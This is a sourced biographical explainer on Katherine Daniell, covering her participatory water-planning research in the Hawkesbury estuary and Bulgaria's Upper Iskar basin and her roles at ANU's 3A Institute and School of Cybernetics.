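# Katherine Daniell: from participatory water engineering to the ANU School of Cybernetics

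## Who is Katherine Daniell, and what path has her career taken?

Katherine Daniell is an Australian engineer and governance researcher who directs the School of Cybernetics at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. For more than a decade before she turned to AI, she studied how officials, engineers and local people work together to plan for rivers, estuaries, floods and droughts. She is still a professor in ANU's Fenner School of Environment and Society.

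Cybernetics is the study of how feedback and communication steer systems of people, machines and environments. Feedback means that the result of an action shapes what whoever acted does next. For example, someone in a shower turns the hot tap, feels the water and turns the tap again. If the pipe is long, the warmth arrives late, so the person keeps turning the tap and the water ends up scalding. The fault is in the loop between the person, the tap and the boiler, even though the tap and boiler work properly, and this is the kind of problem studied in cybernetics.

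Daniell trained in participatory water management, in which the people affected by decisions help plan and manage water alongside officials and experts. Her 2012 book, *Co-Engineering and Participatory Water Management*, makes a largely practical case for this approach. A single institution seldom has all the relevant knowledge about a river or controls all the resources a plan would need. In the older approach, experts built a model and managers based their decisions on it. People who stand to lose from a decision can criticise such a model for its narrow scope or uncertain inputs, and can question the experts' right to make value judgements for everyone else. *Implementing Participatory Water Management*, a 2012 editorial by Von Korff, Daniell and colleagues, describes water disputes of this kind, with their high complexity, uncertainty and conflict, as "wicked problems".

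In *Co-engineering Participatory Water Management Processes* (2010), Daniell, White and colleagues distinguished three levels: the river or estuary with its users, the planning process that produces decisions about it, and the team that organises the planning. Feedback can pass between these levels. For instance, participants' answers to a questionnaire after one workshop can lead the team to change the next.

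### Adelaide, France and the doctorate

Daniell graduated from the University of Adelaide in 2004 with a double degree in civil engineering (with honours) and arts. That December, when she was 23, she and another Adelaide engineer, Olivia Thorne, became the first South Australians to win a General Sir John Monash Award (University of Adelaide, *Adelaide students receive John Monash Awards*, 2004). The award was worth up to $150,000 over three years, and selectors looked for academic excellence, leadership and community service. The John Monash Foundation lists her as a 2005 scholar in *Prof Katherine Daniell*, since that was the year she took the award abroad. She later served on the scholarship's selection panel for the Australian Capital Territory (2009–2011 and 2015–2016) and on its national panel (2013–2014).

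In March 2005 she was due to start at ENGREF, the French national school of rural engineering, water and forestry. Her doctorate carries the name AgroParisTech because ENGREF merged into that larger institute in 2007. It is a joint doctorate with ANU, known as a cotutelle (French for joint supervision), in which the candidate enrols at two universities, usually in different countries, has a supervisor at each, and writes a single thesis that both recognise.

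Daniell's 2008 thesis is titled *Co-engineering participatory modelling processes for water planning and management*. "Co-engineering" is her term for the joint work of the team that initiates, designs and carries out a participatory process. "Participatory modelling" means building a shared description of a problem with stakeholders, in diagrams, games or software, to help them decide. She ran a pilot in Montpellier and then worked on two larger cases, an estuary on the edge of Sydney and a river basin near Sofia, Bulgaria.

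Daniell was developing her method well before she finished her thesis. In December 2006, a hydrology symposium in Launceston, Tasmania, included a paper by Daniell, White and colleagues (2006), *Towards an art and science of decision aiding for water management and planning*. The decision theorist Alexis Tsoukiàs was a co-author. He had set out the stages through which an adviser and a client work, from describing the situation to recommending a course of action. Daniell based her own procedure on his account, adapting the stages for cases where several organisations have to decide together and there is no single client.

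Another author was Nils Ferrand of Cemagref, a French public research institute for agricultural and environmental engineering that was later renamed IRSTEA. Daniell also worked there. The John Monash Foundation lists IRSTEA among her former employers but gives no job title or dates, so it is hard to say how far her employment overlapped with her doctorate. Ferrand and Dominique Rollin, both from the institute's research unit on water management and water users, were among Daniell's co-authors on the 2010 article about the Australian and Bulgarian cases.

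### Policy work at ANU

By 2010 Daniell was at ANU's Centre for Policy Innovation, and the publisher's note to her *Co-Engineering and Participatory Water Management* (2012) lists her as a Research Fellow there. She also worked at ANU's Centre for European Studies and at the HC Coombs Policy Forum in the university's Crawford School of Public Policy. Her biographies don't date these posts, and some may have overlapped.

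Part of Daniell's work was on joint projects between ANU and the Australian Public Service, the country's federal civil service. The rest was international cooperation. The ANU Fenner School of Environment and Society, in *Katherine Daniell*, highlights two European Union projects, PACE-Net and its successor PACE-Net+, which aimed to develop a "bi-regional dialogue" between the Pacific and Europe on science, technology and innovation. This means that the two sides talk as regions, instead of relying only on agreements between individual countries. That matters for small island states with few researchers, since hardly any of them could maintain separate science relations with each European government.

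Daniell also taught during the same years. She gave executive courses for the Australian National Institute for Public Policy on multi-level governance, in which local, regional, national and international bodies share decision-making. Rivers are a standard case because a catchment can cross several council areas, a state border and, in Europe, national borders. She convened undergraduate and master's courses on environmental policy and on participatory resource management at the Fenner School, ANU's school for environmental research.

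By about 2016 or 2017, according to a biography at The Conversation, a news site for academic writers, Daniell was a Senior Lecturer at the Fenner School and the university's European Research Development Manager, a job in building and managing research cooperation. Little of this work involved engineering pipes or dams. Her publications stayed close to water, but she must have spent much of her time getting researchers, civil servants and foreign partners to work together.

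AI first appears in the record of Daniell's career with the 3A Institute at ANU, where she was Research Lead by 2018 while keeping her Fenner post, according to Earth Forum 2018's *Dr. Katherine Daniell*. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell set up the institute in 2017 with Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, and became the first director of the School of Cybernetics that grew out of it in 2021, according to *Dist. Professor Genevieve Bell* by ATSE, the Australian academy of technological sciences and engineering.

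ANU's biographies don't give the date of her promotion to full professor, but it can be narrowed down. She was still a Senior Lecturer in 2018. An undated biography, Policy Forum's *Katherine Daniell*, lists her as an Associate Professor and still Research Lead at the 3A Institute. The Australian Water School's *Katherine Daniell* describes her as a professor in the School of Cybernetics and convenor of its master's programme. The School opened in 2021 and she gave up the convenorship in 2022, so if that biography was accurate when written, she was promoted no later than 2022. However, the Water School lists it beside an October 2024 event, and the text may have been out of date by then. She was promoted by March 2024 at the latest, when the ANU School of Cybernetics gave her title as Professor in *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024).

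Before she became director, she was also Associate Dean (Education) in the ANU College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics, responsible for teaching across the college.

### Honours and outside offices

Daniell is a Chevalier, or Knight, in the French Ordre National du Mérite. General de Gaulle founded the order in December 1963, and it ranks second among France's national orders, after the Legion of Honour, as the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs explains in *France honours DVA staff member*. Knight is the first of its grades. The year of her award is probably 2021. Her 2018 biography lists the Monash scholarship and other honours but not this one, and the School's announcement of March 2024 includes it. Between those dates, ANU records one "national/international honour" for her, in 2021. (It records another in 2025, which is too late to be the French order.)

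Her main continuing tie to France is the Australian-French Association for Research and Innovation (AFRAN), which promotes research cooperation between the two countries. She was already its president when The Conversation published her biography, and ANU still lists her as president in 2026. AFRAN relies on volunteers. Campus France's *Join the AFRAN Network* reports that it has a local hub in every Australian state and offers funding for researchers, doctoral students and young professionals to go to France and elsewhere.

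Daniell wrote in her foreword to AFRAN's *The role of research and innovation in industry, policy and public dialogue* (2024), the programme for its ninth annual forum, that the association had about a thousand members from universities, government, industry and community organisations. Educagri's *Launch of the AFRAN-Agrifood hub in Canberra* gives a figure of 1,200. Membership was free in 2024, so neither figure is much of a guide to how many people take an active part. The forum met at ANU for three days that November, with support from the Australian industry department and the French foreign ministry. Its panels covered topics close to Daniell's earlier policy work, including the obstacles to using evidence in policy and the difficulty of turning research into products.

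She also sits on the World Economic Forum's Advisory Council on the Top 10 Emerging Technologies, which advises on the Forum's annual list of ten technologies to watch. The Geneva-based Forum runs the yearly Davos meeting of political and business leaders. ANU's research portal, which includes prizes as recent as May 2026, and a biography at the International Federation for Systems Research both list her membership as current. In June 2024 Daniell spoke on the panel about that year's list at the Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China, as the ANU School of Cybernetics reported in *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024).

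Most of her other positions concern water. She is a member of Engineers Australia's National Committee on Water Engineering and an editor of the *Australasian Journal of Water Resources*. She also belongs to Initiatives of the Future of Great Rivers, an international group of specialists on the world's large rivers. She was first a fellow of the Peter Cullen Water and Environment Trust, which trains water and environment professionals in leadership and in using science to inform policy, and had joined its board by 2018. Her ANU School of Cybernetics profile, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, still lists her as a director, while the biography on the university's portal mentions only the fellowship. She is probably still on the board, but the evidence is weaker than for AFRAN.

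The same profile lists her as a current member of the Independent Hydroclimate Science Expert Panel for the Murray–Darling Basin, but that entry looks out of date. Hydroclimate is the part of climate that affects how much water there is, such as rainfall and evaporation. The basin is Australia's largest river system and crosses four states. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority, a federal agency, plans how much water users may take from it. Under the Water Act of 2007, the authority's Basin Plan must identify the risks that climate change poses to the water supply.

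A committee of officials from the basin's governments agreed in September 2022 to set up the panel, which began work in late 2023. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority wanted a review of existing modelling methods, then initial guidance on building scenarios for the whole basin, and finally longer-term guidance looking as far as 2050. The initial guidance was to be used directly in a study of the basin's future water, which would inform the 2026 review of the Basin Plan. The panel had seven experts, supported by two early-career scientists. It has since delivered its third and final report, Young, Cleugh and colleagues' *Long-term guidance for assessing hydroclimate risks*. HARC, one member's consulting firm, now refers to the panel in the past tense in *Murray-Darling Basin Independent Hydroclimate Science Expert Panel*.

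The scope of that last report helps explain Daniell's place among the modellers. Young and colleagues examined how the Authority itself perceives and deals with climate risk, as well as the technical questions of simulating rainfall and river flow.

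## What did her research on water planning find?

Daniell's main finding is that the people who organise public participation can change its results through bargaining that participants rarely see. At an estuary near Sydney, the organisers wanted state agencies to back their plan, so they kept residents out of a workshop they had promised them. In Bulgaria, researchers gave up part of their study so that a flood-prone district could have an action plan. She has much less evidence on whether the water in either place is now better managed.

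When Daniell began, researchers had tested many methods for involving the public and had studied how participants responded. They had paid little attention to the teams that organised the workshops. She and her colleagues searched fields from engineering to organisational psychology and found only partial precedents. Syme and Sadler had noted in 1994 that researchers and practitioners can want different things from the same planning process. Creighton's 2005 handbook on public participation set out the organisers' tasks but had little on how people from different organisations work together.

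Organisers make many choices before any participant arrives. In her 2012 book, Daniell asks who picks the participants, issues and methods, and whether anyone monitors the people who make these choices. In *Designing Participation Processes for Water Management and Beyond* (2010), Von Korff, D'Aquino, Daniell and colleagues found a shortage of research on how to design participation.

### How co-engineering works

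Daniell divides co-engineering into three phases. Co-initiation covers the first conversations, the search for funding and the agreement to have a participatory process. In co-design, the team chooses participants, methods and a timetable. In co-implementation, it runs the workshops and processes the results. The phases often overlap. In the Australian case, the organisers spent about eight months on initiation and early design, twice as long as the workshops took.

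Daniell distinguishes the planning process from the team that organises it. Participants in the process decide what to do about the water, for instance whether to spend money on sewage treatment or on boating controls. The organisers decide who is invited, how many meetings there are and what question the meetings address. An organiser can therefore limit the outcome by dropping a workshop or narrowing its topic, without openly opposing anyone's proposal.

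An outsider would have had trouble observing this kind of bargaining. Daniell used intervention research, in which the investigator takes part in changing a situation and studies what follows. She helped design both processes and kept notes on what her colleagues said and felt. She also interviewed one other organiser in Australia and four in Bulgaria, for one and a half to six hours each, and compared her notes and the interviews with emails, minutes, recordings and questionnaires.

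Daniell and her co-authors interpreted the disputes using a scheme from negotiation theory that sorts bargaining by how much weight people give to their own aims and to the other side's. People who care about both collaborate to find a solution that serves everyone. In "distributive" bargaining, each side defends its own position, and one side's gain is the other's loss. People may also compromise, give way or avoid the issue.

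Several of Daniell's collaborators were also her research subjects. Ian White, of ANU's Fenner School, had worked on the method with her since Daniell and colleagues' 2006 paper, and had earlier co-written a study of a participatory modelling game on an atoll in Kiribati. Nils Ferrand designed methods with her in France. Peter Coad managed the estuary for a Sydney council, and Irina Ribarova was a researcher at a university in Sofia. The 2010 article describes the organisers by role rather than by name, but most of them are fairly easy to identify from its references and author list.

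### The Lower Hawkesbury estuary

The Lower Hawkesbury is a drowned river valley on Sydney's northern fringe, with sandstone cliffs, national parks and a large fishing and oyster industry. Councils, state departments and a water utility each managed part of it, and the existing plans covered separate creeks and bays. In *Lower Hawkesbury Estuary Management Plan*, Haines, Fletcher and colleagues (2008) reviewed the results of the plan for Berowra Creek. The responsible bodies had fully carried out 112 of its 139 actions, but some threats to the creek remained, and nobody had a defined way to measure whether the plan had met its objectives.

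In 2006 Hornsby Shire Council proposed to prepare a single plan for the whole lower estuary with neighbouring Gosford City Council. Coad, Hornsby's estuary manager, wanted to involve the public, and Daniell needed a case for her doctorate. She offered her help for free, and the council's tender required the winning contractor to use the workshop results. A consortium of the engineering consultancy BMT WBM and the planning firm SJB Planning won the contract, with Philip Haines of BMT WBM as project manager.

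The process consisted of three workshops over four months, with 38 participants in all. At the first project meeting, Coad had asked the team to follow the Australian and New Zealand risk management standard, so they treated the things people valued about the estuary as "assets" and the threats to them as "risks". Thirty people came to the opening workshop in November 2006 and helped draw up a list of nine assets, including scenery, working ecosystems and local industries.

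In *Integration of Environmental Risk Assessment within Estuary Management Planning*, Coad, Haines and colleagues explain how the scoring worked at the next workshop. Participants considered 16 risks, such as climate change and inappropriate development. For each risk, they scored the seriousness and likelihood of damage to every asset from 1 to 5. They also scored how well current management dealt with the problem and how uncertain they were. The team averaged the scores across the nine assets, then lowered the seriousness and likelihood averages where management was effective and raised them where uncertainty was high. They used the results to class each risk as acceptable, tolerable or intolerable.

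Averaging can make a severe risk to one asset look minor for the estuary as a whole. A risk that scored 5 for local industries, such as oyster farming, and 1 for the other eight assets would average about 1.4.

Participatory modelling on the Hawkesbury used cards, score tables and diagrams. At the last workshop, small groups drew a map for each risk showing its causes, its effects, possible remedies and who might carry them out. The 16 maps had 900 elements in total. The organisers merged these with measures from scientific reports and existing plans into a list of about 250 actions.

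The organisers nearly cancelled the remaining workshops. About a month before the second, Haines proposed doing the rest of the work in-house because the first had already produced so much information. Daniell objected that this contradicted his earlier argument for workshops, that participants would make decisions consultants would otherwise have to justify. He then offered to keep the strategy workshop but drop the one on risk, which he thought too difficult for a large group, and suggested using a small group of experts instead. Daniell replied that risk assessment is very subjective, so the people whose support the plan needed should take part.

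Coad, who had been listening in silence, explained that state agencies would eventually fund the plan's actions, so he needed their backing, and that their staff might speak more freely without residents in the room. Daniell warned of a backlash. Haines suggested letting Coad choose between no workshop, an expert group, an agency-only meeting and a meeting for everyone. Coad chose the agency-only meeting, but the team also invited industry and commercial representatives, who might have money to put into the plan. It left out residents and local user associations.

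Daniell could accept this because her thesis needed a participatory process but didn't need everyone at every meeting. However, the argument had damaged her trust in Haines. She later realised that he was running several other projects under severe time pressure, which probably explains his proposal better than any dislike of participation.

The agency-only meeting took place on 15 February 2007, according to Hornsby Shire Council's *Summary Report* (2007), which Daniell wrote for the council and the consultants. Of the meeting's 20 participants, 13 answered a question on whether the activities had helped them share their views, and 11 of them agreed while two were neutral. These answers and written comments such as "good, honest discussion" support Coad's prediction. But seven people did not answer, and nobody ran a mixed meeting on the same questions for comparison. The opening workshop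 had reduced confrontation between residents and the water utility over treated sewage, even with both groups in the room.

Daniell's prediction also came true. One community member phoned Haines to ask whether she could still attend, and he or the team refused. The agencies and businesses then ranked the risks without her. At the final workshop, on 1 March, she wrote that her exclusion had been a "very disempowering experience". She thought the agencies could still have met separately if the invitation letter had explained the decision differently. An evaluator interviewed her during a break, and Daniell made a point of drawing her into the discussion. The community member ended her questionnaire by hoping that the agencies and the community would adopt the plan.

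This matters for the plan's content as well as residents' feelings. Coad and colleagues write that "a risk assessment will always be biased by who participates". They suggest that the community may have lacked the expertise for detailed analysis. The 2010 account of the meeting gives the impression that money, agency support and a consultant's workload had more to do with the decision. Daniell co-wrote both papers, and the contrast between them is a good reason to study the organisers.

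Both councils accepted the plan in March 2009, after a period of public comment.

### The Upper Iskar basin

In the Bulgarian project, researchers wanted to test a method for managing floods and droughts together, and they did not have to produce a plan. The project was part of AquaStress, a research project funded by the European Union. The Upper Iskar basin, near Sofia, had recently suffered from both floods and droughts, and a forum of local stakeholders had asked for help coping with such crises and getting institutions to coordinate.

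Three researchers from outside Bulgaria designed the process at a meeting in Paris in July 2006. They planned for six groups, from national policy makers to the citizens of Elin Pelin, a flood-prone municipality. Participants described how the water system worked, drew maps of causes and values, and developed possible responses. The project ran two rounds of interviews and 15 workshops over a year, and paid participants to attend.

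Daniell and colleagues give the total as about 135 participants, but an appendix to the same article refers to 60 paid participants. The smaller number fits better as a count of different people, because the project was designed to bring the same groups back repeatedly. The first 13 workshops averaged eight people each and the last two averaged 26, for a total of roughly 156 attendances.

Control over the process shifted during the year. At first Ribarova, who organised the work in Bulgaria, said that she did not understand the proposed process and would give it only minimal support. Just before the fourth series of workshops, the Bulgarian facilitator abruptly left for another job and Ribarova took over. Daniell joined the project around the same time.

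The researchers had planned to compare flood and drought strategies in the final workshop using software, from another part of AquaStress, that ranks options against several criteria. Daniell doubted this would work because the earlier workshops had not produced clearly defined strategies. She also wanted participants to leave with something useful. Ribarova learned in Brussels that European regional development money might be available for flood management, and asked whether the workshop could write an action plan for the flooded area instead.

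Ferrand, the French research director, saw that this would leave the software untested, draw attention away from drought, and produce a plan for Elin Pelin that would interest participants from elsewhere less. But the project's manager at his institute, who had just met flooded residents, liked the idea, and Ferrand agreed to it with conditions.

A second disagreement followed over how to run the day. Ribarova disliked Daniell's plan to split participants into subgroups for topics such as construction, education and crisis management. Ferrand sent a rebuttal, and Ribarova backed down by email, writing "this is your study, you are the experts". Daniell then arrived in Bulgaria a few days early and went through the reasoning with her in person. They kept most of the design but shortened the workshop so the policy makers would stay to the end.

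Participants left with a set of flood projects that they could put into funding applications. Daniell and colleagues do not report that any of them received money. All 28 people present at the end agreed that the meeting was important and deserved to be held, 15 of them "entirely". But earlier workshops had scored about as well, so the result is weak evidence that switching to an action plan made participants more satisfied. AquaStress lost several of its research objectives, as Ferrand had predicted, while Daniell met all of hers.

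The article makes the surprising suggestion that the language barrier helped. Because the workshops were in Bulgarian, the foreign researchers had to let local people run them, who gained skills and began to pursue their own aims. That is plausible, but the facilitator's departure could also explain much of this change, since Ribarova might otherwise have stayed in the background.

### How strong is the evidence?

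Daniell analysed both disputes after arguing for one side in each, and her thesis depended on the outcome. She and her co-authors knew this was a problem. An external evaluator attended all the workshops and some of the design meetings in each country, and other team members checked the interpretations.

These safeguards help, but the evaluators were fairly close to the work. Natalie Jones, who evaluated the Australian process, is a co-author of the 2010 article. Jones and her co-authors acknowledge that she arguably became one of the organisers when she helped repair relations with the excluded residents. In Bulgaria, the evaluator was a colleague from Ribarova's own university, and AquaStress paid for the work.

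The authors chose their two episodes from a longer list in their appendix, which describes eight events across the two projects and counts the Australian dispute as two. In one of the other events, which is less flattering, the Hawkesbury team accepted a change of agenda that stakeholders wanted. This built trust but made the validity of the risk model questionable. In Bulgaria, the local organisers imposed the choice of citizen representatives on the foreign researchers, and it remained a source of tension.

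Daniell's central hypothesis in the book is that co-engineering *can* critically affect a participatory process and its outcomes. Two well-documented cases are enough to show that it can, and the changes are easy to trace: residents missed a workshop, and a study of floods and droughts ended with a plan for floods.

Her advice on how to set up a team has much weaker support. Daniell and colleagues suggest including a manager with money or authority if the aim is action, and letting researchers lead if the aim is for people to learn from one another. They base this on a comparison of a management-led project in Australia with a research-led one in Bulgaria. The projects also differed in language, length, pay and political setting, and they call their conclusions speculative.

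The number of people needed to organise such processes also deserves more attention. Fifteen people helped organise the Australian workshops for 38 participants, and 30 helped organise the process in Bulgaria. If the figure of 60 Bulgarian participants is right, there was one organiser for every two participants. Many of these roles were small, but a council without visiting researchers might struggle to fill them.

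Questionnaires completed at the end of a workshop measure what people thought of it that day, not whether an estuary became cleaner or a town safer from floods. Berowra Creek shows that completing a plan does not necessarily solve the problem. There is some evidence that cooperation on the Hawkesbury lasted. Hornsby Shire Council's *Minutes of the 38th Meeting of the Lower Hawkesbury Estuary Management Committee* (2019) list Coad and a community representative as present, ten years after the councils accepted the plan.

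Planning has since moved to a larger scale. Six councils and the state government are working on a ten-year programme for more than 145 kilometres of tidal waterways, according to The Hills Shire Council's *Have Your Say on the Hawkesbury-Nepean Coastal Management Plan*. This is consistent with the whole-of-estuary approach of 2006. But Hornsby Shire Council's *Overview of Stage 1 Scoping Study of the Hawkesbury* describes management up to that point as often segmented, so the earlier plan had evidently not led to coordinated management of the whole river. Isolating the effect of the workshops would require comparing the estuary with similar ones where planning took place without them.

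### From the thesis to multi-level governance

The 2012 book builds on the two main cases in Daniell's 2008 thesis and discusses them alongside work on river restoration in Germany, farmers' water use in Algeria, and water and sanitation in Kiribati. It also covers the Montpellier pilot, where one question was whether participatory modelling needs a computer simulation. A survey of water governance and recommendations for practice make it more useful to people who run such projects.

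Christine Kirchoff, then a research fellow at the University of Michigan, reviewed Daniell's book in a water resources journal in June 2013. She thought it filled an important gap and praised its detailed accounts of the cases. Her main complaint was that it covers so much literature so thinly that readers will struggle to understand co-engineering until about halfway through. She also noted that the Montpellier pilot involved only nine students.

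Daniell then co-edited two books. *Understanding and Managing Urban Water in Transition* (2015), edited with Quentin Grafton and others, is about water in cities. *Multi-level Governance: Conceptual Challenges and Case Studies from Australia* (2017), edited with Adrian Kay for ANU Press, covers social policy and spatial planning as well as water.

The 2017 volume addresses a problem that had also arisen in the Hawkesbury dispute, where Hornsby's council could write an estuary plan but needed state agencies to fund it. The contributors, who include academics and former public servants, ask how arrangements between levels of government can work over time and who is accountable for shared decisions.

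## What part did she play in the 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics?

Daniell was at the 3A Institute (3Ai) almost from the start. She led its research, helped design and run its master's degree, and now directs the School of Cybernetics, which grew out of the institute. Genevieve Bell founded both bodies, so Daniell is not a co-founder of either, though she has a strong claim to credit for the degree.

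### What the institute was for

ANU launched the 3A Institute with Data61 in September 2017 as part of a ten-year plan to expand engineering and computer science, according to OpenGov Asia's *ANU announces 10-year plan to develop Artificial Intelligence capabilities*. Bell had arrived that February after 18 years at the American chipmaker Intel, where she used social research to guide product design (Policy Forum's *Genevieve Bell*). She wanted to "build a new applied science", and The Canberra Times' *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion* reported that she had five years to do it.

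Bell drew on history, arguing that people had created engineering, management science and computer science when new technology outgrew the existing professions. In a 2017 talk described by the blog Higher Education Whisperer (2017), she started with engineers in revolutionary Paris and moved on to the Wharton business school and the beginnings of AI research. She thought computer science and engineering were two ways to approach the new problem, but left open the possibility of a third.

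The problem was how to manage cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Partnership on AI's *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)* describes them as autonomous systems "super-charged" by big data, connected devices and AI. Bell wanted people to ask about the autonomy and agency of such systems and the assurance people can have in them, and the institute takes its name from these three terms.

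For a driverless shuttle bus, autonomy concerns what the bus can do without a person operating it, such as whether it can drive in heavy rain. Agency concerns how much the bus may decide and who sets the limits. It might drive itself well but not be allowed to leave its route when a road is closed. Assurance concerns the grounds that passengers, regulators and insurers have for relying on the bus. Bell included risk, indemnity (who pays for damage), privacy and trust under assurance. A bus with excellent brakes can still do badly on assurance if nobody has decided who pays after a crash or who may watch its camera footage.

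James (2024) writes in *Six ethical questions to ask when designing AI* that Bell also asks how people interact with a system, what would indicate that it works well, and what its designers intended. Punctuality and safety are both reasonable indicators for the bus, but a timetable that improves one may harm the other.

These questions help find gaps in a design, but they don't come with a way to measure the answers. Bell accepted something close to this criticism in 2022. In *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, the reporter Brandon How recorded her view that cybernetics practitioners need to do better at studying metrics.

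### Was Daniell a co-founder?

Coverage of the launch uses "co-founded" to refer to Data61, not Daniell. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell* says Bell established the institute and founded the School. When the School announced Daniell's appointment as director in 2024, it said she had been part of the community "since the early days of the 3A Institute" and credited her with "a key role" in establishing the School.

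Nobody has published the date Daniell joined the institute. She was Research Lead by Earth Forum 2018, so she arrived between the launch and that event. Bell had told The Canberra Times that she would spend the year after the launch finding top researchers. Bell probably recruited Daniell during that year, in which case the institute already had a director, a partner and a mission when Daniell arrived.

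She had more influence on the School than on the Institute, because when ANU created the School she had already been running its central degree for about two years.

### The Master of Applied Cybernetics

The institute admitted students before it had a finished theory. *Building a new branch of engineering* (Daniell, 2020) uses the phrase "teach it into existence" for this approach. Staff wrote a course from the research they had, brought in practitioners and real cases, watched what students did with the material, and revised it. By 2020 the institute was also calling its goal a new branch of engineering, whereas Bell had spoken of an applied science in 2017.

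Daniell explained the aim with a comparison to food that she had heard from a Fenner School colleague, Lorrae van Kerkhoff. Multidisciplinary work is like a salad, in which each ingredient stays recognisable. Interdisciplinary work is like a casserole, in which some ingredients dissolve into a sauce that holds the rest together. Transdisciplinary work is like a cake, because nobody can get the eggs and flour back out after baking. She admitted that the teaching staff had only reached the salad or casserole stage. An anthropologist, a lawyer and a physicist could each teach their own way of analysing a system, but the students would have to combine these approaches themselves.

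She also argued that a new field retains the values of its first members. Her examples include the Macy conferences of the 1940s and 1950s, where the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on cybernetics, and a French circle called the Group of Ten. She wrote that the conferences encouraged analogies between humans and machines, while the French group had more philosophers and politicians and took more interest in what distinguishes living things. If she is right, the choice of students for the first few classes mattered as much as the syllabus.

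Sources differ on how quickly the degree was developed. Introducing an interview with Daniell, the John Monash Foundation credits her with establishing the programme "in only five weeks". But Bell said that a pilot curriculum had started in September 2018 (iTnews' *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute*), and the institute planned to hold the master's launch event on 15 February 2019. The John Monash Foundation's *John Monash Scholars design a world-first graduate program* describes Daniell and the researcher Amy McLennan, another Monash scholar, as still designing and prototyping the degree as applications open for 2022. Five weeks may be how long one stage took, such as preparing the first version, but the whole degree took longer.

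Sources differ on when Daniell became convenor, the academic in charge of the degree. Her profile at the ANU School of Cybernetics dates the role to 2019–22, while her biography at IFSR, the systems research federation, gives 2018–22. The IFSR dates probably include the 2018 pilot, which came before the first master's class in 2019.

#### Who got in and who paid

For the first class, the institute looked for people who could cope with uncertainty and work with others very different from themselves. Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank helped fund the students, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020). The companies also suggested ideas to explore and introduced the students to people in industry. This showed students how large firms use AI, though the arrangement is slightly awkward for a degree meant to make people question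 such systems. KPMG's James Mabbott called the project a "logical extension" of the firm's work on data and digital transformation.

Selectors choose each class as a group, looking for a mix of backgrounds, experience and demographics, according to the John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021*. Applicants do not need an undergraduate degree if they have enough professional experience. By 2020 the institute's staff and students included people trained in nuclear physics, law, journalism, architecture and health science.

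The classes are small. Eleven students took the course in 2021, and the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics 2027 Application Pack* gives an expected class size of about 12 to 20 for 2027. Even if every class since 2019 had reached 20, 160 people would have taken the degree by the end of 2026. That is very few for a new profession, although small classes are sensible when the staff are still working out what to teach.

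Students now pay fees unless they win a scholarship. The indicative fee for the one-year course in 2027 is $39,925 for Australians and $57,640 for international students. All students have to study full-time on the Canberra campus, which must rule out many of the mid-career people the degree is meant for.

#### What students did, and what people made of it

According to ANU's learning outcomes for 2021, students learn methods for analysing cyber-physical systems and apply these methods to decisions. They also build such systems and present their projects at an annual Demo Day. The course therefore requires engineers to deal with law and ethnography and lawyers to get hardware and software working.

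Julian Vido, one of the 11 students in 2021, found the technical side hard. In *Cybernetics* (Science Meets Business), he recalled "a new thorny engineering problem" every week. In his essay *How the ANU Master of Applied Cybernetics shifted the way I thought* (Vido, 2022), he was positive overall and credited the degree with developing his thinking about the challenges of technology. But the School published the essay, and he addressed it to prospective applicants, so it isn't much evidence of what a typical student thought.

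The ANU School of Cybernetics reports that graduates have gone on to senior roles in digital, data and AI work in government, non-profits and industry. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the degree selects people with professional experience, some of whom would have reached senior posts anyway.

Outsiders could find the project difficult to grasp. The blogger behind Higher Education Whisperer, who followed Bell's work with interest, admitted to getting lost partway through Bell's 2017 talk, and shortly before the master's launch wrote of the promised new science, "Exactly what that is, I am not sure" (Higher Education Whisperer's *Launch of the ANU 3Ai Masters Program 15 February* (2019)).

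Daniell had her own doubts about how new the experiment was, writing in her 2020 essay that it might produce a radical departure or "just another turn of system science". So far the second looks closer to the truth. The institute set out to create a field and ended up inside a School named after one that dates from the 1940s. That is a more modest result than the one Bell promised in 2017, though not necessarily a failure, since an old field can be the right one for a new problem.

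### From institute to School

Sources give three plausible starting dates for ANU's School of Cybernetics. *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), from the School itself, gives 2020. How's report gives the beginning of 2021, which fits Bell's directorship from 2021 to 2023. OpenGov Asia dates the official launch to 29 November 2022. Most likely, ANU formally established the School in 2020, began running it in 2021 and held the launch ceremony later. The School was still gaining staff in mid-2021, when Ben Swift announced his move from the university's School of Computing (Swift, 2021, *Moving to the School of Cybernetics*).

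The 3A Institute became part of the School, which offered a PhD as well as the master's. The subject matter also widened. Bell argued that the systems worth studying always include people, ecology and technology. Daniell had pointed out that cybernetics applies to steam engines, Aboriginal fish traps and the overland telegraph across Australia as much as to AI. The telegraph, for example, depended on operators, power supplies and access to land as well as on wire.

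Daniell turned this interest in history into a research project in 2023. According to ANU's research portal, she led Bell and six others for about eleven weeks from July in using the "pre-histories" of cybernetic systems to generate questions about future robots and AI-enabled systems. Old systems are useful for this purpose because their long-term effects are already visible.

### Daniell as director

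Bell became ANU's vice-chancellor, the head of the university, in January 2024. An acting director and the leadership team ran the School until Daniell began a two-year term as director on 25 March.

ANU has been inconsistent about her title. The School of Cybernetics called her Director in its announcement, but six months later it repeatedly called her Interim Director, and she used the word "interim" herself. She saw an advantage in taking over from within, because it kept the School stable during the change.

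Her two-year appointment was due to end in March 2026, but the School's profile still listed her as Director that July, and its news page called her "Cybernetics director" in September. ANU evidently extended or renewed the appointment, but it is not clear for how long.

Early in her term, Daniell said the School, which had put much of its effort into explaining what cybernetics is, was now getting comfortable with how to use it. This change was probably overdue, given how puzzled some outsiders had been.

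The School's first two PhD graduates, Lorenn Ruster and Ned Cooper, did some of that more practical work. Both had taken the master's first, and they graduated at the start of 2026. Ruster, who had also worked on Daniell's 2023 project, studied how entrepreneurial organisations can build responsible AI practices into their work from the outset. Cooper wrote his thesis on participation in machine learning research and development, and then took a research post at Cornell University. Both topics fit the institute's original aims well, but two doctorates in about five years are too few to judge the School's research as a whole.

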